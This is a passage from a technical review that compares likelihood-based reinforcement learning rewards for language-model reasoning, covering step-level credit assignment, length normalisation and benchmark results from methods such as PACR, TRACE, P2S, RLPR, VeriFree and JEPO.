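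With a reference-answer reward, the model still writes the trace, but most of the formulas don't include the trace's length, so padding it doesn't raise the reward unless the extra words make the reference more likely. NOVER's length correction is an exception. In the example with a perplexity of 5.41, lengthening the trace from 300 to 3,000 tokens improves the corrected value from 1.29 to 1.21 even if every reference token keeps its probability, although NOVER's separate efficiency reward discourages longer traces.

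## What changes when single reasoning steps are scored?

A reward for the whole trace does not show which parts of the reasoning helped. If a 20-step trace scores well, all 20 steps become more likely, including the useless ones. To score steps separately, the trainer cuts the trace off after each step, appends the reference answer and computes its score there. Let F_k be the score after the first k steps and F_0 the score without any reasoning. The reward for step k is the change in score:

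$$g_k=F_k-F_{k-1}$$

When the rewards of all T steps are added up, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}g_k=F_T-F_0$$

This holds whether F is the sequence probability P, the mean token probability M, the summed log-probability S or the mean log-probability L. The step rewards always add up to the gain of the whole trace, and the choice of F determines how much each step gets. Steps that leave the score unchanged get no reward, so adding them as padding doesn't increase the total.

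The identity also limits what step rewards can achieve. Suppose the trainer credits each step with its own gain and all later gains. Step k then receives F_T − F_{k−1}. Because F_{k−1} is fixed before the model writes step k, it acts as a baseline, and the trace term is the same on average as if every step had received the final score F_T, though it may be less noisy. Step rewards change the average only if the trainer departs from this sum, for example by discounting later gains or ignoring losses.

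### Gains in nats

Under the summed log-probability, a step's reward in nats is the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the probability of the reference. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, use this reward and rewrite it with Bayes' rule:

$$g_k=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,z_{\le k})}{\pi(y\mid x,z_{<k})}=\log\frac{\pi(z_k\mid x,z_{<k},y)}{\pi(z_k\mid x,z_{<k})}$$

Here z_k is the step itself. The right-hand side compares the step's probability with and without knowledge of the answer. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information, and it measures how much information the step gives about the reference answer. *IG-Search* (2026), which rewards search queries in a similar way, notes that such a gain is not Shannon's information gain, which is an average over possible outcomes rather than a value for a single known answer.

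In one PACR example, a step that introduces Vieta's formulas for a cubic equation raises the answer's log-probability by 4.83 nats, making the answer about 125 times as probable. The routine algebra around it raises the log-probability far less. When GPT-5 compared pairs of steps from correct traces to choose the more critical one, it picked the step with the larger gain more often than chance.

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues also prove that the average gain cannot be negative if the steps are sampled with the answer in view. But during training, the model writes its steps without seeing the answer. By the same algebra, the average gain is then zero or less in nats, and exactly zero in probability, provided the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. In practice they are not quite consistent, because the trainer measures the chance that the model gives the answer immediately, after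 a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and more reasoning can raise that chance on average.

### Early steps and late steps

Suppose the reference answer is one token long. One step raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.10, and another raises it from 0.50 to 0.59. Both steps add 0.09 to the probability, but the first adds 2.30 nats to the log-probability and the second adds only 0.17. The table shows a trace that contains both steps. Its last column uses a third rule, explained below.

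| Step | Probability before and after | Gain in probability | Gain in nats | Gain by share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.10 → 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.61 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.59 → 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.42 |
| Total | 0.01 → 0.95 | 0.94 | 4.55 | 3.44 |

Step 1 earns about 10% of the total credit when steps are scored by probability and 51% when they are scored by log-probability. Log-probability therefore gives more credit to early exploratory steps and less to late steps that confirm an answer. There is a good case for using it when the model is narrowing down possibilities. If one step reduces 100 equally likely candidates to 10 and the next reduces 10 to 1, each gains 2.30 nats, but their gains in probability are 0.09 and 0.90.

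A drawback of log-probability rewards is noise at very low probabilities. A chance movement from 0.0001 to 0.0003 adds 1.10 nats to the reward, more than a rise from 0.4 to 1. Scoring individual steps makes this worse, because each step gets only part of the trace's total gain but just as much noise. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2 s, whether they are one step apart or twenty.

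Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, object to raw log gains for another reason. They train search agents, which look for an answer over dozens of tool calls, and score each call with a frozen copy of the original model. If the mean log-probability L rises from −5.1 to −5.0, the model is still far from the answer, but a rise from −0.2 to −0.1 removes half of the remaining gap. The raw gain is 0.1 in both cases. They therefore reward the relative reduction in the gap:

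$$g_k=\log\frac{-L_{k-1}+\varepsilon}{-L_k+\varepsilon}$$

With their ε of 0.1, the late improvement earns 0.41 and the early one 0.02. The sum of these rewards depends only on the first and last scores. In the table, this rule moves much of the credit from step 1 to step 4.

Tao and colleagues compared the rules on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 30.0 when trained on the final outcome alone, 32.4 with raw gains in L added, and 35.5 with the relative rule instead. This suggests that raw log gains give too much credit to early steps, at least for search. However, each figure comes from a single run, and Tao and colleagues did not test plain probability gains.

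An early search may also show no gain until the agent opens one of the pages it found. Tao and colleagues therefore score each call by a discounted average of its own gain and the gains of the next few calls. Averaging over moderate windows of calls led to results of 34.7 and 35.6, while the longest window led to 28.9, which was lower than training on the outcome alone.

*TreeHCA* (2026) scores an agent's turns by the differences in L between them. *RREDCoT* (2026) uses differences in the sequence probability of the reference answer and adds the same difference for a reference solution. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) build *A²TGPO* on IGPO, an earlier method that uses differences in the n-th root of P. They note that early and late turns typically have gains of different sizes, partly because one very informative search leaves less for later turns to add. Their method compares each turn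 only with turns at the same position in other traces for the prompt, which removes much of the imbalance between early and late credit.

### Dividing step rewards by the reference length

Within one trace, S and L give each step the same share of the credit, because every step is scored against the same n reference tokens. Across prompts they differ, as they do for whole traces. Under L, the same gain in nats gives a step 40 times as much credit with a 5-token reference as with a 200-token one.

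A fixed threshold for a useful step is therefore stricter for some prompts than for others, depending on the length of the reference answer. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measure gains in L over steps of about 350 tokens and find that only 4% exceed 0.5. A gain of 0.5 makes a one-token answer 1.6 times as probable and a five-token answer 12 times as probable. For a 200-token reference, it requires the summed log-probability to rise by 100 nats. A threshold of 0.5 on S has the opposite problem, since a 200-token reference can pass it with an average gain of 0.0025 nats per token, which may be only noise.

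A threshold of zero avoids this, because a step that raises one of P, S and L raises all three. One version of PACR rewards a trace only for the share of its steps with a positive gain, so it would give the same reward with any of the three.

SWAP, a method from Li, Li and colleagues, also uses the size of the gains. When a response is too long, SWAP spreads a penalty over its steps with weights proportional to exp(−g/τ), where g is a step's gain and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 1, and one step adds 2 nats to S while another adds nothing. Under S, the useful step gets 14% as much of the penalty as the useless one. Under L with a 200-token reference, it gets 99% as much, so the penalty hardly distinguishes between them. SWAP was trained on mathematics problems, whose answers are usually short, so the effect there is probably small.

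TRACE's relative rule largely avoids the problem. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by n gives

$$\log\frac{-L_{k-1}+\varepsilon}{-L_k+\varepsilon}=\log\frac{-S_{k-1}+n\varepsilon}{-S_k+n\varepsilon}$$

so the length matters only through the constant. It cancels completely in PACR's other version, which rescales the discounted sum of gains from each step onwards to between 0 and 1 within the group.

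### Adding an outcome reward

Most of these methods add step rewards to a reward for a correct final answer. Gains in probability add up to at most 1 over a trace, so they are easy to balance against an outcome reward of 1, but gains in log-probability have no such limit.

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions. After each question, the model earns λ times the increase in the secret word's log-probability, or zero if it falls. Training worked best at λ = 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 and above. At 0.1, raising the word's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 earns 0.68, less than a reward of 1 for winning.

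That weight would not suit references of other lengths. If the same 6.8 nats came from a 200-token reference, dividing by length would reduce the bonus to 0.003. If the reasoning instead added 0.1 nat to each token, the summed bonus would be 2, twice the reward for winning. Group standardisation would not correct this, because Auzina and colleagues add the rewards before standardising. SWAP and A²TGPO standardise the step rewards separately and then add the outcome advantage, which makes the weight less dependent on reference length.

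Setting negative gains to zero made training more stable, since large ones could otherwise overwhelm the outcome reward. But the step rewards then no longer sum to the net change in log-probability. If a model's probability for the secret falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then recovers, the model receives 1.61 nats of reward for no net progress. A penalty for using more turns discourages this. SWAP prevents it by rewarding only gains above the previous best score, although a trace that finds the answer and later loses it still keeps its reward.

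The 4-billion-parameter model won 33.7% of test games when trained with the step reward, compared with 24.4% when trained on outcomes. PACR also raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.0 points over outcome rewards on three models. For the two Qwen2.5 models, most of that gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

Step rewards seem to work less well alone than combined with an outcome reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 47.7% in mathematics before training, 45.4% after training with only SWAP's step reward, and 53.4% after training with both rewards. The step reward included a length penalty, which may explain part of the drop.

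### Probabilistic Process Supervision

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, compare each step with a "gold" chain of reasoning instead of with the previous step. To get the gold chain for a question, their method, Probabilistic Process Supervision, shows the model the question and the reference answer and has it write several chains. It discards badly formatted chains and keeps the one that gives the reference answer the highest summed log-probability.

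The trainer then cuts each sampled trace into equal steps. After step i, it measures how much the trace so far, p_i, helps the model continue the gold chain from some point t to the end. Write s_t for that remainder and p_masked for the same text with its content masked. The reward is the largest gain over all starting points:

$$r_i=\max_t\big[\log\pi(s_t\mid x,p_i)-\log\pi(s_t\mid x,p_{\text{masked}})\big]$$

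The reward for the last step is instead log π(y | x, z), the summed log-probability of the reference answer. The step rewards do not add up to the whole trace's gain, because each is measured against its own masked text. The maximum also compares remainders of different lengths, so if a step makes every token of the gold chain slightly more likely, the sum favours the longest remainder, whereas a mean would not.

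The combined reward is a weighted average of the step rewards, in which step i has the sigmoid weight 1/(1+e^{−i}). The weights are 0.73 for the first step, 0.88 for the second and at least 0.95 after that, so the average favors later steps only mildly.

The trainer uses the step rewards only when no trace in the group answers correctly, so the model can still learn from partly correct attempts. Otherwise, it uses the outcome reward for all well-formatted traces. Badly formatted traces always get −1. Since log-probabilities can fall well below −1, the formula allows a badly formatted trace to outrank a well-formatted one when the reference is long or improbable.

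Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on DROP, whose questions about Wikipedia passages require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and on open-ended medical questions. All answers had at most 50 characters. Accuracy is the average verdict of three AI judges.

| Method | DROP | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| P2S | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on word overlap | 68.4% | 22.4% |
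| RLPR | 67.6% | 22.9% |
| DRO | 66.7% | 20.9% |
| VeriFree | 63.3% | 22.2% |

P2S also uses an outcome reward and gold chains, so its lead over RLPR does not isolate the effect of scoring steps. The ablations on DROP isolate it better. Removing the step rewards lowered accuracy to 68.4%. Keeping them but choosing the gold chain at random gave 66.2%, and weighting all steps equally gave 68.0%. Both are worse than using no step rewards, so step rewards helped only when the gold chain was well chosen and later steps counted for more. Adding the step and outcome rewards together, instead of using the step rewards as a fallback, gave 69.9%.

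## What do training comparisons show for short, checkable answers?

To isolate the effect of the reward formula, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (February 2026) trained the same model on the same questions and changed only the reward. They used two mathematics datasets whose answers a program can check. The trained models had similar accuracy when they always chose the most likely next token. They differed much more in accuracy when they sampled their answers, and in how much probability they gave to the reference answer.

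### Two models on two datasets

The models were the 3-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. MATH supplied about 7,000 training problems and DeepScaleR about 39,000. Each training step used eight questions, with 4 or 32 traces per question and a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO). For comparison, the researchers trained with a checker that gave 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for an answer it could not parse. In both training and testing, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

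The table gives results for groups of 32, averaged over two random seeds. Each cell lists greedy accuracy (%), sampled accuracy (%) and the perplexity of the reference. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, while sampling draws each token according to the model's probabilities.

| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
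| Checker | 42.7 / 41.4 / 13.9 | 55.9 / 55.4 / 8.3 | 28.6 / 28.5 / 16.9 | 38.3 / 38.6 / 34.9 |
| Sequence probability | 44.2 / 41.4 / 7.1 | 56.5 / 53.3 / 5.9 | 31.8 / 28.5 / 10.3 | 38.7 / 36.8 / 15.3 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 / 3.0 | 57.4 / 47.3 / 2.0 | 30.8 / 21.7 / 3.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 / 2.3 |
| Summed log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 / 2.2 | 56.8 / 44.2 / 1.6 | 32.4 / 18.0 / 2.3 | 37.9 / 25.8 / 1.8 |
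| Mean log-probability | 43.7 / 34.8 / 2.3 | 56.1 / 42.5 / 1.6 | 32.2 / 18.3 / 2.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 / 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning without a trace | 14.4 / 10.0 / 2.6 | 18.3 / 12.0 / 2.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 / 2.7 | 11.5 / 6.5 / 2.1 |
| No training | 17.1 / 10.8 / 67.3 | 21.2 / 16.6 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 5.2 / 137 | 14.0 / 11.0 / 13.1 |

All five rewards more than double the greedy accuracy of the untrained models. Some of that gain may come from learning to write answers in the dataset's format, since the test requires an exact match. The choice of reward changes greedy accuracy by less than two points in three of the four columns. In the fourth, Llama on DeepScaleR, the four likelihood rewards are also within two points of one another, and only the checker is further behind.

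The Llama results are probably more informative than the Qwen results. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama models. If a Qwen model can improve that much without a meaningful signal, its gain on MATH is weak evidence that one signal is better than another.

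### Sum or mean of the log-probabilities

Dividing the log-probability by the reference length made almost no difference to accuracy. With groups of 32, the averaged and summed versions differed by at most 0.7 points in greedy accuracy and 1.7 points in sampled accuracy. With groups of 4, the largest gap in greedy accuracy was 2.2 points, for Qwen on MATH, which was smaller than the summed version's reported uncertainty.

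Training with the sum gives slightly lower perplexity than training with the mean for both models, on both datasets and at both group sizes. One might expect the mean to do better, because the mean log-probability and the reported perplexity both give every answer equal weight. One possible cause is that, for an answer of n tokens, the fixed penalty for moving away from the original model is n times stronger relative to the mean than to the sum.

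### Why sampling hurts the log-probability rewards

With sampling, the rewards rank in the same order in nearly every column. Compared with greedy decoding, the checker and the sequence probability lose at most 3.3 points, the mean token probability loses 6 to 10, and the log-probabilities lose 9 to 14. The order is reversed on perplexity.

Both patterns come from how strongly each reward makes the model concentrate probability on its most likely answer. For example, suppose two models answer the same 100 questions with one-token answers. Their most likely answers are right on the same 43 questions, but one model puts nearly all its probability on its most likely answer.

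| Model | Reference probability on the 43 questions | Reference probability on the other 57 | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.98 | 0.001 | 43% | 42% | 52 |
| Soft | 0.70 | 0.08 | 43% | 35% | 4.9 |

Greedy decoding doesn't distinguish between the models because it uses only the ranking of the answers. Sampling penalises the soft model, which draws a wrong answer 30% of the time on questions where it favours the right one. Perplexity penalises the sharp model for the 57 questions on which it gives the correct answer almost no probability.

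Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain their results by how each reward treats a correct answer that the model considers unlikely. Lowering that answer's probability from 0.01 to 0 barely changes a probability reward but sharply reduces a log-probability reward. Models trained on log-probabilities therefore keep some probability on every plausible answer and are seldom confidently wrong, as expected from a proper scoring rule.

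Training on the sequence probability also has a built-in advantage, because it maximises expected sampled accuracy under exact matching. Training with the checker maximises essentially the same quantity, and for Llama the two methods reach the same sampled accuracy on both datasets.

Lower sampled accuracy does not necessarily mean worse reasoning, and sampling at a lower temperature can recover part of the loss without further training. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong answers 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the right answer to 0.94. The paper reports only greedy decoding and a temperature of 1, so it is unclear how much accuracy an intermediate temperature would recover. The untrained models have identical greedy scores in every run, which suggests that the researchers decoded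 the traces greedily as well as the answers. If so, the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy includes the effect of sampling worse traces as well as worse answers.

Perplexity is a poor guide to accuracy. Llama has a perplexity of 2.6 on MATH and gets 14% of the problems right when fine-tuned to answer without a trace, but has a perplexity of 7.1 and gets 44% right when trained on the sequence probability. Low perplexity is useful if someone will use the model's probabilities, for example to decide when to trust an answer, but it doesn't make up for wrong answers.

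### The mean token probability in between

Results for the mean token probability lie between those for the sequence probability and those for the log-probabilities. From the scoring argument alone, we would expect it to produce models as sharp as the sequence probability does, because both scores are linear.

The answer term is a likely reason. When a trace leads to a wrong answer, the sequence probability hardly trains the model on the reference, whereas the mean still trains it on the later tokens even if the model gave the first token a low probability. The mean also gives credit for near misses. If the reference is 3/4 and the trace leads to 3/5, most of the reference's tokens are still easy to predict, although an exact-match test would give the answer zero reward.

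Pooling several traces shows where the remaining overconfidence lies. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also averaged the probability of each reference over 32 traces before taking the logarithm. These are the log-probabilities per token for Qwen on MATH, where fine-tuning without a trace scores −0.69:

| Reward | One trace | 32 traces pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Mean token probability | −0.68 | −0.42 |
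| Sequence probability | −1.77 | −1.03 |

When the traces are pooled, a model trained on the mean token probability does nearly as well as one trained on the log-probability. Its individual traces put most of their probability on different answers, but together they give the reference a reasonable probability. The model trained on the sequence probability still does worse than plain fine-tuning, so on some questions nearly all of its 32 traces must give the reference almost no probability. The other three combinations of model and dataset show the same pattern.

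### JEPO with groups of four

JEPO's reward depends on the whole group of traces, which makes it harder to compute efficiently for large groups, so the researchers tested it only with four traces per question.

| Model and dataset | Summed log-probability | JEPO | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 40.6 / 31.8 / 2.3 | 43.2 / 35.9 / 3.4 | 40.5 / 38.0 / 13.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 51.7 / 36.4 / 2.0 | 54.0 / 42.6 / 2.2 | 54.6 / 48.8 / 5.9 |
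| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.9 / 15.6 / 2.8 | 28.2 / 19.2 / 5.8 | 27.0 / 23.5 / 19.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 36.2 / 22.3 / 2.0 | 37.0 / 27.1 / 2.6 | 37.6 / 31.3 / 12.1 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues see no strong difference between JEPO and the summed log-probability reward under greedy decoding, and conclude that JEPO's extra complexity is not worthwhile here. That is fair for greedy accuracy, but JEPO's sampled accuracy is 3.5 to 6.2 points higher in every row. Its perplexity is also worse in every row, so it lies between the other two rewards on both measures. This fits JEPO's group reward, which can still be high when one trace misses the reference if another finds it. When the researchers pooled 32 traces, JEPO's log-probability came within 0.07 nats per token of the summed log-probability reward's.

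They also believe that sampling at a temperature of 1 explains why the plain log-probability did poorly on MATH in the experiments of Tang and colleagues. Their own sampled results support this, but an experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that it is not the whole story. They trained Qwen3-4B on a set of 12,000 mathematics problems and used greedy decoding on every test except AIME 2024:

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC | Minerva | OlympiadBench | GSM8K |
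|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 83.8 | 18.5 | 62.5 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 92.7 |
| VeriFree | 84.6 | 21.5 | 62.5 | 42.7 | 50.2 | 92.6 |
| JEPO | 83.0 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 92.0 |

JEPO scored lower than VeriFree on all six tests, though often by little. LaTRO, a related method that also rewards the summed log-probability, did slightly worse than JEPO or tied with it. The gap between JEPO and VeriFree was largest on tests that have few problems or differ most from the training set, and these are single scores, so they do not overturn the result on MATH. But they leave open whether probability rewards have a small advantage even without sampling. On noisier questions from the web, JEPO's traces shrank to almost nothing and the model performed worse than before training.

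### Likelihood rewards against a checker

With groups of 32, likelihood rewards beat the checker on greedy accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons across both models and datasets. Kwiatkowski and colleagues state that every likelihood reward does so, but in their results for Qwen on DeepScaleR, the checker reaches 38.3%, compared with 37.9% for the summed log-probability and 38.1% for the mean log-probability. These differences are much smaller than the checker's reported uncertainty of 2.4 points, so they don't show that either kind of reward is better in that setting.

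With groups of 4, the likelihood rewards beat the checker in only 10 of 20 comparisons. All five do worse than the checker for Qwen on DeepScaleR, and only JEPO beats it for Llama on MATH. The abstract's wording, "comparable or better", fits the data more closely.

The scale of the rewards may have affected this comparison. The checker's reward is 90 points higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, while a sequence probability cannot exceed 1. The penalty for moving away from the original model has the same coefficient in both cases. Unless the researchers rescaled the probabilities, this penalty constrained the likelihood-trained models far more strongly.

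In other comparisons, likelihood rewards also perform about as well as checkers, or somewhat better. Zhou and colleagues compared training with VeriFree to training with rewards from a language model that had been trained to judge answers, using questions from many subjects. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the judge. The scores were 63.5% and 63.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 67.2% and 65.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. They also tested whether using a single reference string limits the model. Adding equivalent ways of writing each answer to the training data improved a small model's mathematics scores only slightly.

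Yu and colleagues found that RLPR, which uses the mean token probability, outperformed a rule-based checker on average across seven benchmarks. The average scores were 26.0 against 25.3 for Gemma 2, 42.3 against 38.5 for Llama 3.1 and 53.6 against 52.6 for Qwen2.5. They trained on non-mathematical questions, where rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, so part of RLPR's lead comes from the checker's errors. On mathematics data, where the checker is reliable, adding the mean token probability to its output raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered it on Minerva from 50.0% to 49.0%.

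### RLPR without token averaging

The largest difference in favour of averaging comes from an ablation of RLPR. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean token probability with what they call the sequence likelihood, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, scores 41.4% and 37.6%, so training with the replacement reward left the model less accurate than no training.

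It is unclear whether Yu and colleagues used the raw product of the token probabilities or its n-th root in the ablation, though the raw product seems more likely. They define sequence likelihood as the n-th root, but their discussion of the ablation fits only the raw product. In that discussion, they also name VeriFree, which uses the raw product, as a method with the same problem. On their code page, they write only "naive likelihood".

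If the ablation used the raw product as its reward, it tested a quantity known to vanish for long references, and these references had no length limit. If it used the root, the result would count against a reward that ranks traces exactly as the log-probability does and often spaces them similarly. That would be hard to reconcile with the results on MATH and DeepScaleR, where log-probabilities matched the mean token probability under greedy decoding. Either way, Yu and colleagues did not test the log-probability itself, so the ablation cannot show that averaging probabilities is better than averaging logarithms.

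A fall below the untrained model is surprising even for the raw product. Zhou and colleagues used this reward in VeriFree to train a Qwen3-4B model on web questions that included longer references. It scored 45.5% on GPQA-Diamond, 63.2% on MMLU-Pro and 34.5% on SuperGPQA, about as well as after training on short references alone (42.4%, 63.5% and 35.1%). VeriFree has an answer term, which RLPR lacks, and does not divide by the group's standard deviation, as RLPR does. The collapse may therefore come from combining the product with RLPR's other components. It could also be a single unstable run, since the ablation gives one score per variant.

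### RLPR against VeriFree

Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with VeriFree's published code and compared it with RLPR:

| Benchmark | RLPR | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.6 | 36.7 |
| TheoremQA | 55.4 | 47.6 |
| WebInstruct, held-out questions | 75.5 | 72.5 |
| MATH-500 | 78.0 | 73.5 |
| Minerva | 56.5 | 49.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.3 | 12.5 |

RLPR scores higher than VeriFree on every benchmark, but the two methods differ in much more than the reward formula. RLPR used about 77,000 difficult training questions with references of any length, while VeriFree used only questions with short references. They also differ in standardisation, filtering and the answer term.

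In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues removed the difference in data by training Qwen2.5-3B with both methods on VeriFree's short-answer dataset, using three prompt templates. RLPR did better throughout and was hardly affected by the template. VeriFree's average score dropped by 8.0 points at step 400 with its own template. That template had given VeriFree its better results with the 7-billion-parameter model, so the sensitivity may depend on the model.

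Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the opposite for sampled accuracy, with the sequence probability beating the mean token probability by 3 to 8 points. Yu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 for RLPR and apparently for VeriFree too, so decoding does not explain the disagreement. The difference may come from the answer term. RLPR reinforces the model's own answers, which tends to sharpen them, much as training with a checker does, whereas the version Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested trains on the reference answer.

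The papers also grade answers differently. Kwiatkowski and colleagues require an exact match, Zhou and colleagues use a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and Yu and colleagues use language models as graders. Gupta and Joshi warn that the same method scores differently under different graders. For example, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scores 37.6% on Minerva in Yu and colleagues' paper and 26.8% in Zhou and colleagues' paper, although its MATH-500 scores are almost identical (63.0% and 63.2%). The Minerva gap is larger than the gap between RLPR and VeriFree, so only scores from the same paper can be compared.

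### Short answers and length effects

These comparisons provide little evidence about what happens as references get longer. For a one-token reference, the summed and mean log-probabilities are equal, as are the sequence probability and the mean token probability. With a few more tokens, the values in each pair differ only slightly. An answer such as "7" is one token long, and a simple fraction in mathematical notation might take about seven. Dividing by token count then changes the relative weight of prompts with these two answers by a factor of seven, compared with 40 for references of 5 and 200 tokens. If most answers in a dataset have similar lengths, training with the sum or the mean gives nearly the same result, regardless of which weighting is better.

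Short references also avoid the main weakness of sequence probability. Before training, Llama reproduces the reference in 10.8% of its MATH samples and Qwen in 16.6%, so many traces earn a substantial reward from the start. Short answers also contain little filler that could outweigh the decisive tokens.

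## What do training comparisons show for long references?

The choice of reward matters more with long references than with short answers, but published comparisons rank the rewards differently. Training with sequence probability hardly improves a model on mathematical proofs. The log-probability rewards match supervised fine-tuning on the probability that the model assigns to held-out references. When a judge compares the models' answers, mean token probability beats log-probability.

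### Likelihood on proofs and instructions

Kwiatkowski and colleagues repeated their comparison on two datasets whose answers no program can check. NuminaProof contains theorem-proving problems that they selected from a larger mathematics collection, and Alpaca contains general instructions, mostly with long answers. Each has about 50,000 training examples and 1,000 for validation. They again trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, with four traces per prompt and a leave-one-out baseline, but this time without a penalty for moving away from the original model.

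Since they could not measure accuracy, the researchers measured the per-answer mean log-probability of the held-out references. Values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | −1.2871 | −1.1838 | −1.3493 | −1.3968 |
| Sequence probability | −1.2859 | −1.1862 | −1.5772 | −1.2982 |
| Mean token probability | −1.1157 | −1.0217 | −0.9513 | −0.8989 |
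| Mean log-probability | −1.1175 | −1.0235 | −0.9449 | −0.8933 |
| Summed log-probability | −1.1124 | −1.0174 | −0.9397 | −0.8903 |
| JEPO | −1.1104 | −1.0218 | −0.9443 | −0.8976 |
| Fine-tuning without a trace | −1.1127 | −1.0172 | −0.9381 | −0.8905 |

On the proofs, training on the sequence probability changes the score by less than 0.003 in either direction, as expected when the reward is practically zero for every trace. On Alpaca, its effect is inconsistent. Llama gets worse, with its perplexity rising from 3.85 to 4.84, while Qwen gains about a fifth as much as it does from fine-tuning. This may be because some Alpaca answers are short. The sequence probability gives these nearly all the weight, and changes that suit a few short answers could help or harm the long ones.

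The other four rewards finish within 0.014 of supervised fine-tuning in every column, a small gap next to the total gains of 0.17 to 0.51. Only the sequence probability falls well below fine-tuning on proofs, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues say in their conclusion that probability-based rewards do. The mean token probability slightly beats the mean log-probability on the proofs with both models, and trails it by about 0.006 on Alpaca. These results are a good reason to avoid the sequence probability for long references, but a weak reason to prefer log-probabilities to averaged probabilities.

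### Sum against mean when the traces are nearly gone

The summed log-probability beats the mean log-probability in all four columns, by 0.003 to 0.006, even though the score is itself an average of mean log-probabilities. This difference is tiny, since 0.005 per token changes perplexity by half a percent and the log-probability of a 200-token reference by 1 nat. The researchers give no error bars for these runs, so the difference could be due to chance, although the sum also gave slightly lower perplexity on short answers. The penalty for moving away from the original model might explain the short-answer result, but it cannot explain this one because these runs had no such penalty.

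By the end of training, the models had almost stopped reasoning. With either reward, their traces had shrunk from between 84 and 474 tokens to between 5 and 17, and an empty trace counts as 5 because of its formatting tokens. The comparison is therefore mostly between two forms of supervised training, one that weights every token equally and one that weights every answer equally.

Weighting all tokens equally, as the sum does, may simply make the gradient less noisy. A standard formula gives the effective sample size of a weighted average as

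$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For one 5-token reference and one 200-token reference, the effective sample size is 205 tokens under the sum but only about 20 under the mean, because the mean gives the five tokens in the short reference much more weight. This calculation assumes the tokens are independent, which they are not. A less noisy gradient could outweigh a slight mismatch with the metric, but nobody seems to have tested this.

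For models trained on the summed log-probability, pooling 32 traces improved the scores on MATH but changed them by at most 0.0001 on the proofs and on Alpaca, which confirms how little the traces contributed there.

The models trained on the sequence probability kept writing long traces for the proofs, but pooling improved their scores by only about 0.001 per token, or 0.2 nats for a 200-token proof. The traces seem to have predicted the proof about equally well, so any reward would differ little between them.

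Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried a warm start, in which they first trained the model to give the reference after traces sampled from the original model. After training on the log-probability rewards, the model's traces were 100 to 200 tokens long, but the likelihood of the reference was still no higher than with fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues beat fine-tuning on proofs with JEPO. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that Tang's group trained about ten times as long as they did, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Kwiatkowski and colleagues may therefore have only matched fine-tuning because their training runs were short.

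Tang and colleagues warn against dividing by the reference length in JEPO, where the division weakens the answer term relative to the trace term. With the plain reward and a leave-one-out baseline, the division weakens both terms equally, so the good result for the mean log-probability on proofs does not contradict their warning.

### Judged answers on four tasks

Xu and colleagues, who developed DRO, measured the quality of the trained models' outputs. They used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 for three tasks with long references and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for FinQA. They tested all the rewards using GRPO with group standardisation, 16 responses per prompt and no answer term.

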